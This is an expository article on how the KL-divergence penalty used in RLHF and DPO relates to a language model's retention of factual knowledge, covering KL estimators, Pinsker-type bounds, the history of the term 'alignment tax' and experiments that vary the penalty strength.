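# Factual retention as a function of KL divergence during alignment training

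## KL divergence, tests of factual recall and the alignment tax

A large language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This later stage, alignment training, changes the same parameters that hold the facts, so it can in principle damage recall unintentionally. During alignment training, developers usually keep the model close to a frozen copy of an earlier version, the reference model. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probability distributions. Factual retention as a function of KL divergence is how much a model still recalls after moving a given distance from its reference.

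### Training with a KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a far smaller set of prompts for which people have written good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which follows SFT, people rank several of the model's answers to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied SFT and then RLHF to OpenAI's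 GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

Pushing hard against a reward model tends to produce text that scores well and reads badly. The textbook by Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

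maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ q )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the model in training, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. The trained model's distribution over answers is p, and the reference model's is q. Both terms are averages over the training prompts. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

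Ouyang and colleagues penalised KL divergence from the SFT model to curb over-optimisation of the reward model. They did not list protecting stored facts as a purpose of the penalty, so the claim that it also does this needs its own evidence.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β barely changes the distribution, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-reward answers. Two answers with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. In practice, training only approximates this solution.

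Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It works on pairs of answers, one that people preferred (y⁺) and one that they rejected (y⁻), and minimises

−log σ( β · log[ p(y⁺) / q(y⁺) ] − β · log[ p(y⁻) / q(y⁻) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. No KL term appears here. The reference model enters through the two ratios, and β again governs how strongly the preference data pull the model away from it.

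Developers can also fix the divergence and let the penalty coefficient β vary. The first RLHF work on language models, from 2019, did this, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. A controller raised β when the measured KL was above a chosen target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update, so that runs with different random seeds ended at the same KL. Later practice moved to a small constant β, and many recent recipes have no penalty at all. Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples from 2026. A study of retention could not meaningfully compare these models by β, but KL can still be measured without a penalty. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which the logged divergence rises and then fluctuates.

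### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models matters.

Reverse KL: KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ p(y) · log[ p(y) / q(y) ]

Forward KL: KL( q ‖ p ) = Σ q(y) · log[ q(y) / p(y) ]

Each sum runs over all possible answers. Reverse KL, which the RLHF penalty uses, weights each answer by how often the trained model gives it, while forward KL weights it by how often the reference model does. Both are zero when the two models' distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

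Take a single question, the capital of Australia, and suppose that only three answers are possible.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, reward for "Canberra" | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Trained, reward for "Sydney" | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Trained, "Canberra" nearly gone | 0.01 | 0.7425 | 0.2475 | 0.86 | 2.09 |

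For the model with the reward on "Canberra", reverse KL is 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.075 · ln(0.075/0.30) + 0.025 · ln(0.025/0.10) = 0.365 − 0.104 − 0.035 ≈ 0.23 nats. The model's divergence has risen even though it has become more accurate, because neither formula depends on which answer is true.

The two models with a reward in their label are both exact solutions of the penalised objective with coefficient β ≈ 0.56 and a reward of 1 for the favoured answer. Their KL divergences differ, at 0.23 and 0.37 nats, because β sets only the weight of the penalty.

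The direction of the KL divergence starts to matter in the bottom row. Forward KL is more than twice reverse KL there, and the gap widens as the correct answer becomes less likely. If the probability of "Canberra" fell towards zero and the other two answers kept the same odds relative to each other, forward KL would grow without limit, while reverse KL would approach 0.92. This is because reverse KL is an average over what the trained model now produces, which would no longer include the correct answer.

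Writers on post-training also use "forward" and "reverse" KL for a different pair of distributions, the model being trained and its training target. Lambert shows that SFT minimises a forward KL, with the demonstration data as the target, and that penalised RLHF minimises a reverse KL, with the reward-tilted reference model as the target. Neither quantity measures how far the model has moved from the reference model.

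### Estimating KL from samples

Real answers are strings of tokens, and there are infinitely many possible strings. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the sum therefore can't be computed exactly for neural language models, so practitioners estimate it. The simplest method samples answers from the trained model, computes the probability of each under both models, and averages log[ p(y) / q(y) ]. For the model with the reward on "Canberra", every sampled "Canberra" contributes +0.41 and every other answer contributes −1.39. The long-run average is 0.23, but an unlucky small sample can give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative.

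A popular fix, which John Schulman proposed in 2020 and is known as K3, adds q(y)/p(y) − 1 to each term. The added term averages to zero in theory and makes every contribution positive (0.07 for "Canberra" in the example, 1.61 for the others). *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that practitioners often prefer K3 for its lower variance, though it gives biased gradients when a training loss includes it, as in the common algorithm GRPO. Amini and colleagues found that K3 does not reliably lower the variance. They started from a GPT-2 model that already wrote film reviews, trained it with DPO to write positive ones, and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 short prompts. The plain estimator gave an average KL of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when it used one sample per prompt. K3 gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3 did worse because some negative reviews were likely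 under the reference model but very unlikely under the trained model, which makes the ratio q/p very large. Both findings can be right, because K3 is stable while the models are close and becomes unreliable as they move apart, which is when forgetting is of most interest.

Their own estimator computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, over the entire vocabulary, at each position of a sampled response and adds up the results. This works because the probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so the KL of a whole response is a sum of per-token terms. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and it reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

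Some papers report KL per token and others per response, which often causes confusion. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats over a 200-token reply but only 0.25 nats over a five-token answer to a trivia question. The source of the text also matters. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that K3 estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL when the tokens come from any source other than the sampling model. Scoring two models on a fixed file of benchmark answers may therefore yield a useful number, but not the reverse KL used in the penalty.

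A reported KL divergence is an average over a particular set of prompts, and training can change a model's outputs a lot on requests for film reviews while hardly changing them on questions about capitals. Amini and colleagues' figure of 6.76 applies only to film-review openings of two to eight tokens. Other papers usually use different prompts, and often a different response length, estimator or direction of KL, so two reported KLs of 10 are rarely measurements of the same thing. Comparisons within one paper, on one set of prompts, are much safer.

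### Four kinds of test

Papers on alignment training report many benchmarks as tests of knowledge, but some of these require hardly any stored facts.

Closed-book question answering is the closest to a direct test of factual recall. The prompt contains a question but no document, so the model has to produce the answer itself. TriviaQA consists of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and NQ-open of questions that people typed into Google. PopQA's questions were generated from a database of facts, and many are about obscure people and works. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, consists of short questions with one indisputable answer, selected to be hard for the models of 2024. A correct answer is good evidence that the fact is in the weights, because guessing a name or a date almost never works. An answer marked wrong is weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because the model may have refused to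 answer or put the right name in a sentence that the scoring program rejects. Scores can therefore change even when knowledge does not. SimpleQA counts refusals separately from wrong answers, which removes part of the ambiguity.

In a multiple-choice test, the model needs to recognise the answer, which is easier than recalling it, and then give its choice in the required form, usually a letter. The standard example is MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects with four options per question. Some subjects, such as mathematics, test calculation as much as memory. Guessing also raises the score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a fall from 70% to 67% means that k fell from 60% to 56%. This calculation is rough, since real models eliminate options and choose some letters more often than others, but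 it shows why small drops on MMLU may understate a loss of knowledge. They may equally reflect no loss at all, if training only made the model less reliable at answering with a letter.

SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension and supply a passage with each question. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage, and later versions add questions that the passage does not answer. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic on what the passage contains. A model could forget every capital city and still do well on both tests, or keep every fact and do worse because it now replies in full sentences where the scoring expects only a phrase. A lower score on either test is therefore almost worthless as evidence of lost facts.

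TruthfulQA is the easiest of these tests to misread, because alignment training can raise a model's score without adding any facts. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) notes that it was designed so that larger models would do worse. A model can hold the correct fact and still repeat the myth, because the myth is common in its training text. It can also score as truthful by making no claim. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Under a prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, it leaned towards being truthful and uninformative, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Askell and colleagues also found that placing TruthfulQA examples in the prompt improved performance significantly, without changing the model's weights.

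### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

Losses of this kind are usually called an *alignment tax*, a term that predates the measurements and did not originally refer to benchmark scores. Wiktionary traces its first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky; both write about AI risk. An essay titled *pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same origin. Christiano meant what is lost by insisting on alignment, the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. Yudkowsky was concerned with time, and in *aligning adds time* he argues that a careful project would need at least 50% longer than a reckless one to build an advanced AI, or two years longer if that is less.

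Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured the alignment tax by running the same benchmarks with and without a long prompt of 14 example conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. On two coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of the small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, though changes in the test's formatting moved scores by much more.

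Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to RLHF. InstructGPT's training, in its basic form, lowered scores on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. These benchmarks test reading, plausibility judgments and translation, and none is a closed-book test of facts. The result is probably the best-known evidence for an alignment tax, and people readily take it to mean that RLHF makes models forget what they knew, which it doesn't show.

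*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* later separated the performance tax from the taxes of development and delay. A model has a performance tax on a capability if it scores lower than its unaligned baseline, and the tax is negative if alignment raises the score. The essay also proposes measuring the tax in computation. If the aligned model matches the old score only by producing two answers and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. Applied to recall, this measure distinguishes facts that the model still produces on a second attempt from facts that it never produces again, whereas a plain accuracy score counts both as errors.

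### What the ideal measurement would look like

A plot of retention against measured KL would settle the question. Retention is the share of closed-book questions the reference model answered correctly that the trained model still answers correctly. Plain accuracy can hide losses because newly correct answers offset them. An experimenter would start every run from the same reference model, vary β and the length of training, save many checkpoints, and plot each one by its measured KL, keeping the direction, estimator and prompts fixed. The results should include KL on both the alignment prompts and the factual questions, since the penalty acts directly only on the former. The factual test would also need a version in which the model cannot decline to answer, so that an increased tendency to decline isn't counted as forgetting.

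Each point on the curve also needs to be reported with the model's reward, because a model that has learned nothing in training will retain everything, and a flat curve made of such models would be no evidence for the penalty. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two estimators, at β between 0.01 and 0.1, and plotted reward against KL. Testing each model on closed-book questions would have added the missing measure of factual retention.

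The shape of the retention curve would matter as much as its height. A plateau followed by a drop would mean that facts are safe below some KL threshold, at least for that model and those prompts. A steady slope would mean that each additional nat of divergence reduces retention by about the same amount. If checkpoints at the same KL and reward differed widely in retention, divergence would be the wrong thing to control.

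## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees about stored facts

A small KL divergence on a question limits how much a model's accuracy on that question can change. This is a theorem that holds for any two models, regardless of how they were trained. The limit is useful only when the divergence is far below what alignment training often reaches, and it applies only to the prompts included in the KL measurement.

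### Pinsker's inequality

Suppose that the reference model answers a question correctly with probability b, and the trained model does so with probability a. If we sort all possible answers into two groups, correct and incorrect, we get a simpler divergence with only two outcomes:

a · ln( a/b ) + (1 − a) · ln[ (1 − a)/(1 − b) ]

The reverse KL between the full distributions is never smaller than the two-outcome divergence, because it equals that divergence plus two non-negative terms, one for changes within each group. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes a proof.

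The next step compares the two-outcome divergence with a parabola. As a function of a, the divergence is zero and flat at a = b, and its second derivative, 1/[a(1 − a)], is never below 4. It therefore grows at least as fast as 2(a − b)², which gives Pinsker's inequality:

|a − b| ≤ √( KL / 2 )

The same argument works with the two models swapped, so the inequality also holds for forward KL. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows accuracy on the question to change by up to 10 percentage points, and 0.5 nats allows up to 50. At 2 nats or more, the inequality no longer limits the change. Amini and colleagues' film-review model was in this range, at 6.76 nats.

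The table gives the smallest reverse KL at which a given fall can happen, assuming only one wrong answer. The last column is for greedy decoding, used in many benchmark runs, where the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Probability of the correct answer | Smallest reverse KL (nats) | Change that Pinsker's inequality allows at that KL | Does the greedy answer become wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
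| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.0008 | 2 points | Yes |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.020 | 10 points | Yes |
| 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.17 | 29 points | No |
| 0.90 → 0.51 | 0.49 | 49 points | No |
| 0.90 → 0.10 | 1.76 | 94 points | Yes |
| 0.90 → 0 | 2.30 | No limit | Yes |

The inequality limits changes in probabilities, which don't always match changes in a greedy decoding score. A KL of 0.0008 nats can be enough to turn a narrowly correct answer into a wrong one, which would count as forgetting on a benchmark. Another model can lose almost half its confidence in an answer, with a KL of 0.49 nats, and still get the same score. A benchmark with many borderline questions could therefore show a lot of forgetting at a tiny KL, although some wrong answers would probably become right as well.

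The third row shows that Pinsker's inequality is loose for facts the model knows well. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 requires about eight times as much KL as a fall from 0.55 to 0.45. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined inequality that is much tighter for probabilities near zero, such as the error rate on a well-known fact.

If a model completely loses an answer that the reference model gave with probability b, the reverse KL on that question is at least −ln(1 − b) nats. This minimum is 4.61 nats when b is 0.99, but only 0.36 when b is 0.3. A limit of 1 nat on every question would therefore prevent the complete loss of any answer with b above 0.63, but not of less likely answers.

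### From one question to an average

The inequality also holds for averages over many questions. Because the square root is concave, the average of √(KL/2) is at most the square root of half the average KL, so average accuracy can't change by more than that. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound on the reward that a model loses on an earlier task. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove one for any score between 0 and 1, but their constant is looser and allows a change of 20 points at 0.02 nats, where the inequality above allows 10. In both results, the KL is averaged over the test prompts, not the new training prompts.

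The guarantee weakens as responses get longer. In the earlier example of 0.05 nats per token, the accuracy of a five-token answer can change by up to 35 percentage points. A 200-token reply has a total KL of 10 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything about its accuracy. Much of that divergence may come from changes in wording that leave the fact intact, but the KL for the whole response doesn't separate these from changes to the fact itself.

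The larger difficulty is that developers usually penalise KL on alignment prompts, few of which may be factual questions. Suppose that 1% of the training prompts are factual questions and that the average KL over all prompts is 0.02 nats, a very tight limit. The factual questions could then have an average KL of 2 nats if the KL on the rest were zero, and Pinsker's inequality would no longer limit the loss.

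A single fact is even easier to lose. Lowering the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats on that prompt. If the prompt is one in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.0018 nats, too little for anyone to notice in a training log. A limit of 0.1 nats on the average would allow the same drop on more than 5% of the prompts.

These are worst cases, and in theory training should not come close to them. If every answer to a factual question receives the same reward, the exact solution of the penalised objective keeps the reference model's distribution on that question, since any change would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. But real training adjusts weights that all prompts share, so an update that increases reward on one prompt can change the answers to another. The penalty counteracts this only if the second prompt, or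 one similar enough, is in the training data.

A limit on KL divergence gives no bound for prompts outside that data. A model could match its reference exactly on every alignment prompt, with a measured KL of zero, and still produce nonsense when asked for a capital city. Nobody expects a real network to do this, because networks generalise from one prompt to another, but that expectation comes from experience with networks, not from the KL figure. *ThinkSafe* likewise cautions that its analysis does not establish that preservation carries over to a different distribution of prompts.

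### A bound on storage

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, apply Pinsker's inequality to what a model has stored, as distinct from what it answers. Their method first trains a model on text about new facts, then uses a variant of DPO to make it state those facts more reliably. The model at the end of the first stage is the reference model for the second. They write accuracy on a fact as the product of storage, the probability that the parameters encode the fact, and access, the probability that the model gives the right answer if they do. With S for the share of facts stored, their bound is

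|S(trained) − S(reference)| ≤ L · √( KL / 2 )

where the constant L expresses how sharply storage can respond to a change in the model's outputs. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that a preference stage near the reference model can improve access while roughly preserving storage.

For this, Yamamoto and Kawahara also need a limit on the KL, which they derive from the penalised objective. The optimal model must score at least as well as the reference model, which has no penalty, so its gain in average reward, Δr, must be at least as large as its penalty. This gives KL ≤ Δr/β. For the model with the reward on "Canberra" in the earlier example, the gain is 0.30 and β is about 0.56, so the limit is 0.54 nats. The actual divergence is 0.23. At β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, a gain of one unit of reward would allow 10 nats, which is far too high for the storage bound to be useful unless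 L is very small. The limit also applies only to the exact optimum. They note that a real model can overshoot it when training goes on too long, and they attribute the late falls in accuracy they observed to overshooting.

The weakest part of the argument is its central assumption, that storage depends on the parameters only through the model's output distribution given the question. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of storage as what the parameters encode. The reference model might have stored a fact but confidently give a wrong answer, which is the problem the paper's method is meant to fix. Further training could then erase the fact without changing the output distribution for that question. The KL would be zero, and the bound would wrongly imply that storage had not changed.

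Defining storage as a property of the outputs removes the conflict, but then the bound is about answers again. If S is the average probability of a correct answer, L equals 1 and the result is Pinsker's inequality. If a fact counts as stored whenever the correct answer is the most likely one, no finite L works, because an arbitrarily small change in probability around 0.5 can switch a fact from stored to not stored.

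As evidence, Yamamoto and Kawahara point to general benchmark scores that barely fell during the preference stage, which they call "corroboration rather than proof". But half of the preference data was general-purpose material added to prevent forgetting, and they did not separate its effect from that of the KL constraint.

### A mixture model of forgetting

Pinsker's inequality limits how far a model's answers can move, but it does not predict which way training will move them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies the direction of movement in a mathematical model simple enough for exact proofs. Two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) of the same shape represent the old and new behaviour. The learner produces the old behaviour with probability w and the new behaviour with probability 1 − w. The goal is to learn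 the new behaviour while giving the old one a chosen share α. Forgetting can occur because w falls to zero or because the centre of the old curve drifts from its correct position.

"Forward" and "reverse" KL here compare the learner with its training target, not with the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone minimises KL( new data ‖ learner ). When the curves do not overlap, this equals ln[1/(1 − w)] plus a term that does not depend on w. The first term falls from 0.69 nats at w = 0.5 to 0.11 at w = 0.1 and zero at w = 0, so the best solution abandons the old behaviour entirely. This is true even if the learner starts with a perfect copy of the old behaviour, because putting any probability on old outputs leaves less for the training examples. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that w = 0 remains the only optimum when the curves overlap.

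For reinforcement learning, they analyse the reverse KL, KL( learner ‖ target ), with the desired mixture as the target. The optimum is w = α, so the old behaviour keeps its share. The centre of the old curve stays nearly still if it starts in the right place. How strongly training moves it depends on the probability of mistaking an old output for a new one, which shrinks rapidly as the curves move apart. With equal shares, this probability is at most 0.30 when the centres are two standard deviations apart and at most 0.006 when they are six apart.

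In this model, the content of the target decides whether the old behaviour survives, whichever direction the KL takes. The forward KL's target has only new data, while the reverse KL's target is a mixture that already includes the old behaviour, so comparing the two does not show that reverse KL protects old knowledge and forward KL destroys it. With replay, where a fraction λ of the fine-tuning examples shows old behaviour, the forward KL is lowest at w = λ. A reverse KL towards a target with only new behaviour would be lowest at w = 0.

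One reason to still associate reinforcement learning with the better target is that the solution of the penalised objective is the reference model reweighted by reward, so it contains everything the reference model can do. How much of the old behaviour survives depends on the reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan get exactly the desired mixture by assuming a reward proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between an output's desired probability and its probability under the reference model. This reward already encodes how much old behaviour to keep, and there is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on people's preferences to resemble it.

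They also give a formula for a simpler reward, with one value for all old outputs and another for all new ones. If the two behaviours start with equal shares and the new one earns one more unit of reward, the old share falls to 27% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it falls to 0.005%, or about one output in 22,000. The old behaviour is still possible, but a test of a few thousand samples would probably miss it.

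With a different reward objective, a positive KL penalty can fail completely. TTT-Discover is a method that keeps training a model while it searches for a solution to a single hard problem. Its objective strongly favours high-reward outputs and includes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model. If the curves do not overlap, any positive penalty keeps w above zero. If they do overlap, as bell curves always do, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the optimum is w = 0 unless the penalty exceeds a critical strength.

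Under reverse KL, replay instead helps with sampling and leaves the optimum unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, so a behaviour that has become rare may not appear in a batch. At w = 0.01, a batch of 64 outputs has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour, in which case the model is updated as if only the new behaviour existed. If old examples replace 10% of the samples, this chance falls below 0.1%. Reweighting the samples corrects for the replacement, and no weight needs to exceed 1.11.

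Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan extend some of their results to more than two behaviours and to other shapes of curve, and leave realistic generative models to future work. For factual recall, the most important omission is the prompt. In the mixture model, old and new behaviour share a single output distribution, so one can gain probability only if the other loses it. A language model has a separate distribution for each question, so it can learn a new style of reply to requests for advice without lowering the probability of "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital. But the mixture model is too optimistic about forgetting in one respect, because training can move each curve's centre separately. In a neural network, the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so learning the new behaviour can damage recall of old facts even when the two kinds of output have nothing in common.

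## Experiments that vary the strength of the KL penalty

To test directly whether the KL penalty protects knowledge, researchers can train the same model several times, changing only the coefficient β, and run knowledge benchmarks on each version. They often vary β, but usually to find the value that gives the best answers. The best-known of these experiments then tested reading, multiple-choice answers, generated biographies or mathematics, but not closed-book recall.

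### InstructGPT and pretraining data

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried to reverse this by increasing the KL penalty coefficient, β, to hold the model closer to the SFT model. Raising β lowered the reward, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered.

Mixing in pretraining data worked better. In this version, PPO-ptx (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm), the objective gains a third term:

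maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ q ) + γ · E[ log p(t) ]

Here t is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets the weight of the new term, which rewards the model for still predicting such text well. Adding this term greatly reduced the performance losses on the four benchmarks, and human raters liked the answers as much as before.

One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the RLHF prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and are far less varied than pretraining text. In the similar set of prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 2.6% were "closed" questions, whose answers should come from a supplied text, as in SQuAD and DROP. A second reason is that the penalty measures divergence from the SFT model. Even an enormous β could only return InstructGPT to that model, so anything that GPT-3 lost during SFT would not be recovered.

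"Open" questions made up 12.4% of the same prompts, so the penalty may well have covered factual recall better than reading comprehension. The benchmark losses can't confirm this because none of the four benchmarks tests closed-book recall.

### Preference training that barely moved MMLU

A stronger KL penalty can preserve knowledge only if training with a weaker one loses some, and on MMLU the loss may be small. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, on 14 preference datasets. Tülu 2 scored 55.4% on MMLU before this training and between 54.7% and 55.7% after it. PPO on five of the datasets gave scores between 54.9% and 56.0%.

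The training did change the model in other ways. Depending on the dataset, the model's safety score after DPO ranged from 58 to 93, and its truthfulness score from 55 to 69. The largest fall on MMLU came after DPO on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even after a correction for guessing, the estimated share of answers the model knew fell only from 40.5% to 39.6%.

Ivison and colleagues report that tuning β was important for performance. But MMLU scores varied so little across datasets and algorithms that moderate changes in β would probably not affect them much either, although a stable score doesn't prove that the model kept every fact.

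### Biographies with and without the penalty

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, came closer to testing recall by asking models to write biographies of 183 people. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B using PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, here with about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. Some runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.02 and others used none.

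The score, FActScore, measures precision. An automatic checker splits each biography into single claims and computes the share that are correct. The last column below is this share times the number of claims, which is roughly the number of correct claims per biography.

| Model | Correct claims (%) | Claims per biography | Correct claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 39.7 | 19.3 | 7.7 |
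| PPO with LoRA and a KL penalty | 39.4 | 26.7 | 10.5 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 38.4 | 33.9 | 13.0 |
| PPO on all weights, with a KL penalty | 34.5 | 37.1 | 12.8 |

Removing the penalty lowered precision by one percentage point. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, so the difference could be noise. By step 180 of training, however, the model without a penalty had about six times the KL divergence of the model with the standard penalty.

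Lower precision is also weak evidence of forgetting. PPO made the biographies longer, and the model trained without a penalty produced about 13 correct claims per biography, compared with fewer than 8 before PPO. A model that keeps all its facts and adds some guesses will have lower precision. To measure retention, an experimenter would have to check whether the claims that the SFT model got right still appeared after PPO, or ask the model about them one at a time.

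The largest fall, to 34.5%, was in a published model whose developers had trained all the weights with a KL penalty. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA limits the damage by itself, because it leaves most of the network untouched. They lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The fully trained model also made the most claims, which may partly explain its lower precision.

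Their models answered general instructions best at a KL of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token. Over a 170-token reply, that would be 8.5 to 20 nats. Pinsker's inequality doesn't limit the change in accuracy above 2 nats, so it can't explain why the models kept their precision.

### The same β can produce very different divergences

Sun and colleagues used β = 0.02 in all their penalised LoRA runs, but the runs did not end at the same KL. They tried several formulas for the penalty, including K3 and the plain log-ratio. KL kept growing throughout training under every formula, and it grew faster with K3 than with the plain log-ratio. A plot of retention against β would have put all these models at the same horizontal position, even though their KLs differed.

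Preference losses such as DPO have the same problem in a sharper form. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write a whole family of them as f(βρ), where

ρ = log[ p(y⁺) / q(y⁺) ] − log[ p(y⁻) / q(y⁻) ]

is the amount by which training has moved the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one. DPO uses f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows. For a given pair of answers, DPO therefore always has some reason to widen the gap, though the push gets weaker. A rival method, IPO, uses f(z) = (z − 1)², which is smallest at z = 1. Its loss pushes ρ towards 1/β and then pushes back if ρ goes further. At β = 1, this target multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The same β can thus hold a model much more tightly under IPO than under DPO.

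Tang and colleagues tested this on summarisation. For each loss, they trained models at a range of β values for 20,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and used a separate preference model to compare the summaries with those of a fixed baseline. As KL rose, the win rate first rose and then fell. The curves for the different losses looked alike, peaking at a similar win rate and KL. But the best β was about 1 for IPO's squared loss and a truncated version of it, and around 10 for most of the others. In a second evaluation, with a different model as judge, the best β for every loss was between 0.1 and 1.

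The divergence a run reaches depends on training time as well as β. A run with a small β soon passes through divergences that a run with a large β reaches late or never, and Tang and colleagues found that the checkpoints from different values of β formed a single curve. A report of retention at β = 0.1 is therefore incomplete without the number of steps, the learning rate and the loss.

DPO and its relatives add a further complication, because their losses depend only on the answers in the preference dataset, whereas reverse KL depends on the trained model's own answers. Tang and colleagues found that divergence measured on the dataset's answers tracked reverse KL closely when β was large but only loosely when it was small. A low β in DPO may therefore give little control over the KL. They measured the quality of summaries, so it remains possible that factual retention depends on something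 other than KL.

### Reasoning training without a penalty

Training for reasoning usually rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Some developers drop the KL penalty in this training to let the model explore new ways of solving problems. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined the drawbacks in *APO*, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images as well as text.

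On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the original model scored 57.8. Training raised this to 60.5 with a KL penalty and 64.1 without one. But Hong and colleagues report that the model trained with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks, and they attribute the difference to forgetting. Some of the loss could be of factual knowledge, since these benchmarks include MMMU, which has university-level questions in many subjects. However, MMMU questions also require the model to interpret an image and reason about it.

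MathVista has a sub-score for textbook questions, which probably depends more on stored knowledge than the rest of the test. The original model scored 60.1 on these questions, and the score fell to 58.2 with the penalty and 58.9 without it. These differences are small and don't suggest that the penalty protected whatever the textbook questions measure.

Hong and colleagues then weakened the penalty only where it seemed most likely to hinder learning, on correct answers to hard questions. If a share d of the sampled answers to a question is wrong, they multiply β for the correct ones by 1 − e^(e(d−1)). A correct answer therefore keeps 74% of the usual penalty when half the answers are wrong, and 29% when seven out of eight are wrong. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1, higher than with either the full penalty or no penalty, and the textbook sub-score to 65.2. The experiment suggests that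 using a single β for all answers is crude, even for the skill being trained.

### Penalising only the distribution over correct answers

In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University take this idea further. They split forward KL in the same way as in the derivation of Pinsker's inequality:

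KL( q ‖ p ) = KL( right/wrong ) + b · KL( q⁺ ‖ p⁺ ) + (1 − b) · KL( q⁻ ‖ p⁻ )

The first term is the two-outcome divergence, and b is the reference model's probability of answering correctly. The distributions q⁺ and p⁺ cover only correct answers, and q⁻ and p⁻ only wrong ones. An ordinary KL penalty applies to all three changes, so it discourages a model from becoming more accurate and from dropping its old mistakes. Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL) penalises only KL( q⁺ ‖ p⁺ ).

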